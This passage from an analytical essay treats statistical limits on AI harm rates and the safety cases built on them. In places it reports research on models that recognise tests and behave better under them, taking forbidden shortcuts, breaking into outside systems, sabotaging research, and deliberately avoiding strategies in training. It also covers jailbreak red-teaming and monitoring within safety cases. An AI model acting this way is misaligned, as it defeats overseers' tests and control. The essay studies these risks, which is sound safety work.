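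The Bonferroni correction fixes only the overall coverage rate. In another of their simulations, one candidate was better and the rest were equal. Corrected 90 percent intervals contained the winner's true value 98 percent of the time overall, and essentially always when the better candidate won. When another candidate won by luck, coverage fell to 81 percent. The correction therefore protects least when the researcher has chosen the wrong candidate. Neufeld and colleagues argue that an interval should instead have the promised coverage among the cases where the same candidate was selected.

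If the models that passed are tested again with fresh prompts, the new limit has at least 95 percent coverage for each of them, whatever its harm rate, because the second test's results are independent of the first's. In the example with 1,000 models, the 117 that passed would take another 299 prompts. About two of the 43 bad ones would pass again, and only those two would get a false limit, which is less than 2 percent of the 117. If the regulator then looks only at models that passed twice, selection again affects the error rate, but much less, because 37 percent of the models entering the second test are bad, compared with 90 percent for the first. About 55 good models and two bad ones remain, so 3.6 percent of the claims are false.

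A regulator who can't run a second test could adjust the limits instead. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes a method that Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published in 2005. It controls the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of false statements among those that a researcher selects. If a researcher selects R of m intervals and wants this share to be at most q, each selected interval needs a confidence level of

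1 − R × q/m.

When 117 of 1,000 models pass and q is 5 percent, the required level is about 99.4 percent. This raises the upper limit after a clean test from 1.0 to 1.7 percent, a limit that holds for every model in the example. The method needs no prior, but the regulator has to know how many models took the test, including those that developers never submitted. If the regulator reports on all 1,000 models, R equals m and the level returns to 95 percent. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) notes that controlling the false coverage rate then amounts to average coverage.

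Even after this adjustment, the guarantee holds only on average across the selected group. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) reports that coverage tends to be too low for the highest-ranked results and too high for more moderate ones. If a developer submits only the best checkpoint, the coverage that matters is that of the highest-ranked result.

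One could also try to calculate an upper limit on one model's risk, given that the model passed. *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (2022) explains why this is impossible without knowing or restricting the selection rule. If a regulator keeps only limits below 1 percent, every limit it keeps for a model whose true risk is above 1 percent is false, whatever method produced it. A limit that accounts for this rule must sometimes be above 1 percent even though the model passed.

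When the rule for passing is known, the calculation compares the result only with other results that would also have passed. In the earlier test of 2,000 prompts, for example, a model passes if it gives at most 12 harmful answers.

| Harmful answers among 2,000 | Ordinary limit | Limit given that the model passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 0.46% | 0.47% |
| 8 | 0.72% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 0.97% | 100% |

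Taking the pass as given barely changes the limit for a model that passes easily, but for a model that only just passes, the result then rules out nothing. In the test with 299 prompts, a model can pass only with a clean result, so once the pass is taken as given, the result adds no information and the limit is 100 percent. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge this general problem and say that unconditional coverage may sometimes be the more realistic goal. For a safety test, it makes more sense to save some prompts for a second round.

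Selection does not always make a claim riskier. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) consider a developer who picks the checkpoint with the best score on a set of questions, trains an update of it and wants to know whether the update is better. Luck probably inflated the winning checkpoint's score, so if the developer compares the two on the same questions, the update is less likely to look like an improvement.

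Their test counts the questions that only the update gets right and those that only the old version gets right. If the update is no better, a question of the first kind is no more likely than one of the second. Suppose there are nine of the first kind and two of the second. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in 11 throws only 3.3 percent of the time, so the developer accepts the update at the 5 percent level. Chen and Li prove that the chance of accepting an update that is no better stays below 5 percent given which checkpoint won, even if the checkpoints tend to fail on the same questions. The developer must fix the recipe for the update before seeing the scores. Reusing the old version's answers also saves money, because 256 new answers give 256 comparisons instead of the 128 they would give on fresh questions.

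This helps a developer avoid replacing a good model with a worse one, but it doesn't help with a limit on the harm rate, because luck in the first test makes the selected model look safer than it is.

### How far a clean test can shift the odds

The odds calculation for the 1,000 models also works for a single model, if the assessor is willing to start with some odds that it is bad. The test enters only through the ratio of the two chances of passing. Kaur builds on this ratio to define the evidential ceiling of an evaluation, which is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk within a given testing budget. For a clean test with n prompts, the odds of elevated risk are multiplied by

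((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^n,

where p₁ is the harm rate under elevated risk and p₀ the rate under acceptable risk. Kaur measures the shift in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. The table applies this to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, with the acceptable rate set at half the elevated one.

| Elevated and acceptable rate | Chance of a clean test at each rate | Odds of elevated risk divided by | Bits |
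|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% and 7.4% | 13.7 | 3.78 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% and 77% | 1.3 | 0.375 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% and 97% | 1.03 | 0.038 |

Suppose an assessor starts with a 90 percent probability of elevated risk, the share of bad models in the example. A clean test lowers this to 40 percent in the first row, but only to 87 percent in the second, where both kinds of model usually pass. A larger benchmark would help, but even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of elevated risk if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

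A single failure can also be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean test, depending on the elevated rate. If that rate is 0.1 percent, one harmful answer among 520 shifts the odds by 0.625 bits toward elevated risk, more than a clean test shifts them the other way. If it is 1 percent, a model with elevated risk would give about five harmful answers, so finding only one is evidence for the lower rate, though a clean test is stronger evidence by a factor of 1.4 in bits.

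The shift needed depends on the starting odds and on how bad each mistake is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, Kaur's rule requires a clean test to divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 100. For rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, this takes 915 prompts. If the odds start at nine to one that the model is unsafe, it takes about 1,350.

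The formula works for any method of finding harm, including a team of experts who adapt their attacks as they go. It then uses the chances that the method finds harm in a model with elevated risk and in one with acceptable risk, in place of the two harm rates. In one of Kaur's illustrations, these chances are 90 and 10 percent, so a campaign that finds nothing divides the odds of elevated risk by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this if its harm rates were 0.1 and 0.05 percent. If the chances are 90 and 85 percent, five campaigns that find nothing provide only 2.92 bits. If both are 90 percent, finding nothing is no evidence, because it is equally likely for either kind of model.

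The gap between the two detection rates therefore matters more than the number of prompts. A developer who reports only that an attack method usually succeeds has given one rate, and estimating it properly requires a reference model known to have the harmful behaviour. The other rate is harder to estimate because it requires a model known to be acceptable. A campaign counts as one trial even if the experts try a hundred prompts, because each attempt builds on the last. If the model under test recognizes the campaign and the reference model does not, the first rate is too high and the result is weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Kaur's rates are invented for illustration, and few developers publish real ones.

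### The base-rate objection

Some philosophers have concluded from examples like the 1,000 models that classical statistics rests on the base-rate fallacy, which is to confuse the probability of a test result given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the result. One of them, Colin Howson, made this argument about classical testing in 1997 and called its reasoning "demonstrably unsound."

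Dethier's *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* describes the kind of example Howson relied on. It resembles the earlier flu test, but only one person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test gives the wrong result 5 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. When a randomly chosen person tests positive, the classical rule seems to recommend concluding that the person is sick, because a positive result is improbable for a healthy person. But the probability that the person is sick is only about 2 percent.

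Dethier defends the answer Deborah Mayo gave at the time, that classical hypothesis tests are for cases in which no prior based on known frequencies exists. The disease example has such a prior, and Fisher, Neyman and Egon Pearson all accepted that statisticians should then use Bayes' theorem. Howson's charge therefore concerns a use of the method that its founders rejected. Likewise, a regulator who knows that 900 of the 1,000 models are bad and picks a passing one at random should use the 63 percent figure, and a frequentist can agree.

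The philosopher Peter Achinstein objected that a low error rate is not a good reason to believe a hypothesis unless the hypothesis also has a high probability. Dethier replies that people usually want knowledge, which requires more than a high probability. Someone with one ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery can be almost certain of losing but doesn't know they will lose, because they would believe the same thing if they held the winning ticket. On this view, knowledge requires a method that would probably have given a different answer if the belief were false, which is what error rates measure.

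The clean test of 299 prompts largely has this property, since a model with a failure rate of 1.01 percent would have failed it 95 percent of the time. Yet more than a third of the models that pass in the example have that failure rate. Dethier's argument gives a regulator a reason to value the first figure, but no reason to ignore the second when deciding whether to release the model, because the expected harm depends on how probable it is that the model is bad.

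The disagreement is sharper when the base rate is known but its relevance to the case is disputed. In Mayo's example, a student, Isaac, passes a college readiness test with the same 5 percent error rates. He comes from a town where only one student in 1,000 is ready for college. If an admissions officer uses that figure as the prior, Isaac's probability of being ready is only about 2 percent even after he passes, so there was hardly any point in taking the test. Mayo considers this unfair because Isaac is a particular person, not a random draw from the town. Dethier thinks the example shows that base rates can cause trouble for Bayesians too, but doubts it will persuade anyone who isn't already sympathetic to classical statistics.

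A model that a developer submits for approval resembles Isaac more than the randomly chosen patient. It has its own training history, so the record of other models may be a poor guide to it. But Mayo's example is persuasive largely because it is unfair to judge a person by their neighbours, and a regulator doesn't owe a model that fairness. If 90 percent of comparable models have turned out to be bad, the developer should have to explain why this one is different, and passing a test of 299 prompts without a failure is only part of that explanation.

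## Whether the model in use matches the model that was tested

All four views assume that M's answers in a test are a fair sample of its answers in use. This assumption can fail in three ways. Users may send prompts that the test left out or included too rarely. M may respond differently to the same prompts, for example because different text precedes them or because it detects that it is being tested. Trials that look independent may share a cause, in which case 299 clean answers provide much less information than the formula assumes.

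### Different inputs

A change in the mix of prompts is the easiest problem to handle, provided that M's harm rate on each type of prompt stays the same. Let w_j be the share of type j in the test, v_j its share in real use, and h_j M's harm rate on that type. If no type is more than R times as common in use as in the test, then

harm rate in use = Σ v_j h_j ≤ R × Σ w_j h_j = R × p.

With R at 5, the developer's 299 clean prompts limit the harm rate in use to about 5 percent instead of 1 percent. Restoring the 1 percent limit requires a limit of 0.2 percent on p, which takes 1,497 clean prompts. If the test leaves out a type of prompt, as with the trigger phrase in the earlier example, no value of R is large enough, so the test gives no limit.

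A developer who knows both mixes can correct for the difference between them by giving each result a weight of v_j/w_j. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published a version of this correction for conformal prediction. But a developer can only guess how people will use a new product, and the correction doesn't help if M's answers to the same prompts change.

### Other agents' answers

Many AI systems now let several models, or agents, read each other's answers before settling on one. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) studies how this affects a coverage guarantee when the developer calibrates a model on questions it answers alone.

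Hu and Su gave four small open models multiple-choice questions from two public benchmarks, one on science exam questions and the other on common misconceptions. A model assigns a probability to each option, and the prediction set contains every option whose probability reaches a threshold. Hu and Su chose the threshold so that coverage, the share of sets containing the correct answer, was 90 percent when the models answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions followed by six short messages from invented colleagues, who all recommended the same wrong option. With the threshold unchanged, average coverage fell to 74 percent. When the colleagues disagreed or all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94 percent.

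The 74 percent is an average over four models that reacted very differently. The next table shows coverage with the unanimous wrong messages, first with one threshold for all four models and then with a separate threshold for each.

| Model | Shared threshold | Own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 61% |

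The first column combines three runs with different messages. In the worst run, Qwen's coverage was 34 percent under the shared threshold, compared with 61 percent under its own threshold. Both columns average 74 percent, so a regulator who saw only the average could not tell that Gemma kept its coverage and Qwen lost much of it.

Llama's 99 percent is misleading too. The shared threshold keeps any option with a probability of at least 0.04 percent. This is very lenient for Llama, which seldom gives the correct answer a probability that low, but the other three do quite often. Llama's own threshold is about 1.3 percent, and using it, Llama also loses coverage.

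Averages over questions can be just as misleading. Hu and Su also combined the four models into a single predictor by averaging their probabilities. Its overall coverage fell from 90 to 76 percent. They then sorted the questions by the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer before it saw any messages. Coverage fell from 87 to 47 percent in the second-lowest tenth, but only from 100 to 97 percent in the top 30 percent.

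Reweighting doesn't help here because each question is as common in use as in the test, so every weight is 1. Calibrating on questions that include the wrong messages brings the combined predictor back to 90 percent. However, its sets then contain an average of 3.1 of the four options instead of 2.4, and the developer has to know in advance what kind of messages the model will see.

The models in this experiment date from 2024 and the other agents were invented, so the size of the drop may differ for current systems. Still, how a model behaves alone is a poor guide to how it behaves with other agents. Gemma and Qwen were about equally confident when they answered alone, but the wrong messages lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.15 for Gemma and 0.75 for Qwen. A developer who plans to use M alongside other agents should therefore include those agents' messages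 in the test. Otherwise the limit from 299 prompts applies only to M working alone.

### Models that recognize tests

A model's behaviour can also change because it recognizes that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than its predecessors. These scores measure how well models can recognize tests when asked, but not whether they think about tests unprompted or then act differently.

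The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, reports a different result from a small experiment on a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 and 53 percent). The experiment covers one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

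Anthropic's own tests of the related Mythos 5.2 suggest the same. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how large this effect is, or whether it makes the model look safer or less safe.

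A safety evaluation can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was wrong. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly. This suggests that a model's belief about what a test measures can matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

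For a confidence limit, the consequence is that p splits into two numbers, a harm rate in tests and a harm rate in use, and the limit applies only to the first. Suppose M recognizes a share r of test prompts as tests and mistakes a share f of real prompts for tests. Suppose also that it never causes harm when it takes a prompt for a test, and otherwise causes harm at some constant rate. Then

harm rate in use / harm rate in tests = (1 − f)/(1 − r).

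If r is 90 percent and f is 10 percent, the ratio is 9, so when the test limits the harm rate to 1 percent, the rate in use can be as high as 9 percent. If M recognizes every test, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that behaves well until it no longer has to, the test sets no limit on the harm rate in use.

Nobody can yet fill in this formula for a real model. The scores from Li and colleagues come from asking models directly, and a model may recognize fewer tests when nobody asks. The assumption that a model causes no harm in tests it recognizes is also extreme, and the OpenAI results show that the error can go the other way. Still, a developer who uses a test limit in a safety case needs evidence about how much the model's behavior in use differs from its behavior in tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined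 to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

### Records from real use

A developer can avoid some of these problems by counting failures in real use instead of in tests, but the records must then be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when a log records a failure but not its type.

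The example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Before looking at the log, an assessor is 90 percent confident that the monitor fails on at most about one decision in nine billion. The assessor then uses conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, to reach 95 percent confidence in a somewhat weaker claim.

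As long as there are no failures, not knowing the type of failure makes no difference. But suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that it failed needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to return to 95 percent confidence. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and assumes that each type has a probability of at least one in a million billion, needs about 10 trillion more. Without that assumption, no number of correct decisions would bring the second assessor back to 95 percent confidence.

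More information leads to a more demanding result because a monitor can meet its overall target while almost all its failures are false alarms. It would be extremely surprising for such a monitor to miss a danger, so a miss counts heavily against the belief that the monitor is good. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can't take this into account. The worst-case method therefore guarantees a cautious answer only for the data the assessor gives it. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the log and using the lowest confidence.

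Real use also makes some failures hard to identify. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, and somebody has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done. A developer whose filter blocks an answer has the same problem. The figures also apply only to one version of the software under one set of conditions, such as dry daytime driving in a city. After a significant update or a change of environment, the assessor needs a further argument that the old record still applies.

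### Doubt about independent trials

Even if the test resembles real use perfectly, the formula (1 − p)^n requires independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. It adds a second number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n clean trials is then

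(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1).

If λ equals p, an earlier failure makes no difference and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. For a harm rate of 1 percent and 299 prompts, the formula gives the following figures.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Chance of a clean test |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent trials) | 5% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 100% | 99% |

In the last row, M fails on either every trial or none, so the chance of a test with no failures is 99 percent however many prompts the developer uses. Salako and Zhao use the example of a nuclear protection system with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. If failures cluster completely, a system that misses the target can pass any number of tests with a probability of up to 0.9999.

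*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs can drift into a range the software handles badly and stay there, a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state, and conditions can become steadily more stressful. Successes can cluster too, if all the tests are too easy or the method of checking answers misses the failures. For example, a grader that can't recognize one kind of harmful answer from a language model will miss it every time.

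Salako and Zhao consider assessors who think independence is likely but assign a 5 percent probability to positive dependence between trials. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence that the system meets its target rises to a peak and then falls toward zero. A simpler case shows how clean tests can reduce confidence. An assessor might assign a 95 percent probability to a harm rate of 0.5 percent with independent trials, and 5 percent to a harm rate of 2 percent with complete clustering. The probability of the worse model rises to 19 percent after 299 clean prompts and 89 percent after 1,000. This happens because a model with independent failures at 0.5 percent rarely produces 1,000 clean answers in a row, whereas the clustered model does so 98 percent of the time.

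This example leaves out the possibility that M is much safer than 0.5 percent, which many assessors would want to include. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results suggesting that doubt about independence does much less damage if the assessor gives some probability to a system without faults. But even if an assessor replaced the 0.5 percent with zero, the probability of the worse model would stay at about 5 percent after any number of clean prompts, because both models nearly always pass. To reduce that probability, the developer needs evidence that the trials do not share a cause, for example from tests with different graders, sources of prompts and conditions.

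### A chance on each use or a doubt about the model

The same distinction determines how risk grows with use. Suppose someone estimates that running an AI system for a month has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 60 months is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent.

But the 5 percent may express doubt about a fixed property of the system. There may be a 5 percent chance that it has a defect that will cause a disaster in the first month, and otherwise it is harmless. The risk is then 5 percent whether the system runs for one month or 60, and running a thousand copies doesn't increase it. Philosophers and engineers call the uncertainty in the first calculation aleatory, meaning due to chance, and the uncertainty about the defect epistemic, meaning due to lack of knowledge.

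Many real risks combine the two. If a defective system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each month, the total risk over 60 months is again about 5 percent. After 12 months without a disaster, the probability that the system is defective has dropped to 1.5 percent. But those 12 months provide no reassurance about a defect that causes harm only in a situation that hasn't occurred yet. The total risk also depends on the system staying the same. If a developer replaced it every month with a newly trained one, each with an independent 5 percent chance of an immediately disastrous defect, the total risk over five years would again be 95 percent.

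M's harm rate p applies to each use, so the chance of at least one harmful answer grows with the number of prompts. If p is 1 percent, that chance is 63 percent over 100 independent prompts. The 5 percent error level of a confidence limit does not grow with more prompts, because a limit that is right stays right as long as M and its use stay the same.

If the limit is wrong, it is wrong for every copy of M at once. Suppose a procedure errs exactly 5 percent of the time. If evaluators apply it separately to 100 different models, they can expect about five wrong limits, and more than ten would be unusual. If a company instead tests one model and runs 100 copies, there is a 5 percent chance that the limit is wrong for all of them; otherwise it is right for all of them. The expected number of models or copies with a wrong limit is five in both cases, but the standard deviation rises from about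 2 to about 22.

An insurer whose thousand policies all cover copies of M therefore depends on a single limit, since no copies will do better than the rest and bring the average down. If M's true harm rate is 1.5 percent and its copies answer 10 million prompts a day, they will give about 150,000 harmful answers a day. The stated limit of 1 percent allowed for at most 100,000.

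## What a statistical bound contributes to a safety case

Whether 100,000 harmful answers a day are acceptable depends on what happens after each one, which a test of 299 prompts doesn't measure. A safety case has to argue from the clean test of model M to the conclusion that M is safe enough to deploy, in several steps that each have their own premise.

### From clean answers to safe deployment

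The grader flagged none of the 299 answers, but to conclude that none was harmful, the developer has to assume that the grader detects harm when it occurs. If it misses half of all harmful answers, the upper limit on M's harm rate doubles to 2 percent. Harm can be missed even when a developer is looking for a specific, serious event. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real outside systems. The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

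The next step is to calculate that a model with a harm rate of 1 percent or more would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. This calculation is valid under all four views if the prompts are drawn independently from one source and the developer fixed the test plan beforehand.

The views differ on how to treat the claim that M's harm rate is below 1 percent. Neyman would let a regulator act on the claim without assigning it a probability. Under the default view, the regulator would have 95 percent confidence in it unless a known fact, such as how common bad models are among those that pass, changes that figure. A Bayesian needs a prior before assigning the claim a probability. Supporters of conditional guarantees accept the limit on M's overall rate but would want separate limits for the types of task that matter.

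All four views then need the match between test and real use, which a confidence level does nothing to support.

The last step in the argument, from harmful answers to catastrophe, is usually the largest. Suppose M will answer a billion prompts, and the safety case must show that the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.1 percent, the example threshold that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues gave in 2024. A harm rate of 1 percent allows 10 million harmful answers, so the chance that any one of them leads to a catastrophe would have to be below about one in ten billion. With a thousand times as many clean prompts, about 300,000, it would have to be below about one in ten million. Evidence for such a figure has to come from studying what people could do with the answers and what would stop them.

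### Confidence across seven components

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates how doubts add up in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. In that case, the developer argues that a model lacks the ability to help attackers much. Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer also claims that it would detect a new kind and take the model offline within seven days.

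Three claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the company shuts the model down within one more day. For each claim, an assessor needs confidence that the evidence is sound and confidence in the claim given that evidence, which makes six components. The seventh is the assumption that the three claims together are enough.

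Barrett and colleagues combine the seven confidences, c₁ to c₇, with two methods from Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The product method multiplies them:

overall confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × c₇.

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

overall confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − c₇)].

With invented confidences of between 60 and 90 percent for the seven components, multiplying them gives an overall confidence of 17 percent. The second method adds up the doubts, which total 150 percent, so it guarantees nothing. For an overall confidence of 95 percent, each component needs about 99.3 percent under either method. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and the seven components are only a fragment of a full safety case. A case with 50 components would need 99.9 percent for each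 to reach the same overall confidence.

They write that multiplying the confidences and adding the doubts both assume independent claims. Only multiplication needs this assumption, because the chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, even when the claims are related. Independence may not hold here, since the same team and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. Adding the doubts is the safer method, and it gives almost the same result as multiplication when every confidence is high.

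Under both methods, a developer who writes down a hidden assumption ends up with lower confidence than one who leaves it out. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for this by hand, which makes the result more subjective. A better remedy, which Barrett and colleagues also discuss, is to support one claim with two different lines of evidence. If each is 90 percent reliable and they fail independently, both fail only 1 percent of the time.

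The assessor still needs a way to estimate the individual confidences. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to estimate the probability that each of eight known objections to the case was valid, over up to five rounds with feedback. The answers were between 62 and 73 percent for seven objections, and 19 percent for the objection that models scheme. The method had been better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus on a selected set of forecasting questions. Repeating the procedure gave similar answers, but 50 instances of one model can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

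### Multiplying a confidence level by a belief

Barrett and colleagues use the default view of confidence, which is a degree of belief that a claim is true. They compare it to a weather forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20 and so is 95 percent sure of tomorrow's forecast. They note that this assumes the past record is a guide to future forecasts. Developers of advanced AI have no long record of safety cases that turned out true or false.

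An expert can enter the test's 95 percent as one of the components before the test is run, but not necessarily after it comes back clean. Suppose the expert is 95 percent sure that the grader works, and thinks that otherwise it recognizes no harm at all. Multiplying the two figures before the test gives a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, that the limit will be right, whatever M's harm rate is.

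After a clean test, the multiplication no longer works. Suppose M comes from the earlier population of 1,000 models, of which 900 are bad and 117 pass the test. A clean result has a 12 percent chance if the grader works and is certain if it doesn't, so the expert's belief in the grader should fall from 95 to 69 percent. Bad models also sometimes pass when the grader works. Given both, the probability that M's harm rate is below 1 percent is only 47 percent. With the same confidence level and initial belief in the grader, it would be 99 percent if 900 of the models were good and 100 bad.

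There are two consistent ways to combine the evidence. An assessor can use a prior to turn the test result into a posterior probability, then add the remaining doubt to the other doubts in the safety case. Alternatively, the developer can combine limits that all have guaranteed coverage. For example, the developer could test M on 299 prompts and a safety filter on 299 harmful answers, and calculate a 97.5 percent upper confidence limit on each failure rate. If neither test finds a failure, both limits are 1.2 percent. Both limits hold at once in at least 95 percent of repetitions, so the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.015 percent of answers are harmful and get past the filter. This assumes that the filter catches M's harmful answers as reliably as the ones in its test.

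A developer can also choose how much uncertainty to put in the claim itself. Barrett and colleagues contrast a strong claim, such as zero risk, with a weaker claim about a rate, which people can believe more firmly. The x + y − xy bound gives the worst case when the rate and the remaining doubt are combined.

### A limit on the share of errors

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The developer trains the agent through debates. One copy breaks an argument into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each is to be true, and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The safety case then has four main claims:

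1. Training has brought both copies close to their best strategies.
2. Agents that play this way give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share of errors below a limit, ε.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with that share of errors.

Buhl and colleagues say that a real safety case should state such claims as probabilities. If we add up the doubt about each claim, 95 percent confidence in all four would require 98.75 percent confidence in each.

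The limit ε would come from a mathematical proof about the debate game and evidence about the training, not from a sample of test answers. It holds only if the agent has learned to play well, the judge is reliable and training continues. It limits only the average error over all the questions the agent receives, so the errors could all fall where the judge is least able to notice them.

This is why the fourth claim needs its own argument. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible and that errors may be coordinated. If ε is 1 percent and the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run, about ten of them could be sabotage. The agent therefore works in an offline data centre, which the developer resets after each run. A separately trained copy checks the final research paper in several debates, and nobody uses the paper unless it passes them all. Repeated debates provide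 little extra protection if they all miss the same flaw.

In the sketch, a setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with the total value at stake, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause and k is the delay before retraining. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions then grows at most in proportion to ρk√T. This bound resembles the regret bounds that Steinhardt defended and has the same weakness when one error is catastrophic.

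Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. The main obstacle is that an agent might deliberately avoid a successful strategy during training so that training doesn't reinforce it, and no one can reliably rule this out.

### Measured rates in an uplift model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) starts with a hypothetical developer's measurements. The developer pays a red team to get harmful requests past an AI assistant's safeguards, and records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes. A separate test measures how much time an attacker would lose to an account ban.

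An "uplift model" turns these times into an estimate of yearly damage:

risk = attempts per year × damage per successful attempt × average chance of success.

The average depends on how long inexperienced attackers are willing to keep trying. Suppose an attacker needs 10 days to make 50 requests to an assistant without safeguards, and finding ways around safeguards takes another 20 days. The attacker's chance of success on day 30 is then the same as it would have been on day 10 without safeguards, and many attackers will have given up by day 30. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant and compares the difference with a threshold.

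The result is an expected value without a coverage guarantee. It averages over attackers and attempts but is conditional on this assistant and its current safeguards. It also depends on the red team being at least as capable as real attackers, and on experts' estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience. If the experts underestimate the damage tenfold, the estimated risk will be ten times too low, however large the red team was. A developer could replace the measured evasion times with lower confidence limits, but this would account for sampling error in only one of the inputs.

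The model assumes that attempts are independent, but a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets any request past the safeguards, would help all attackers at once. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case separately. In their example, the risk takes three months to reach the threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer who responds within one month can keep the risk below it. The safety case therefore has to cover only the next month at any time, but it relies on the developer continuing to test and being willing to restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the parameters highly uncertain and say that the argument is hard to make for harms that require only a few requests.

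### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a practical example of a developer's argument about released and unreleased models. It states its main claims about misalignment in words instead of confidence limits. For example, it says that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Part of the support comes from experience with earlier Anthropic models, which helps only if the new models resemble them. The report lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

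In October, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

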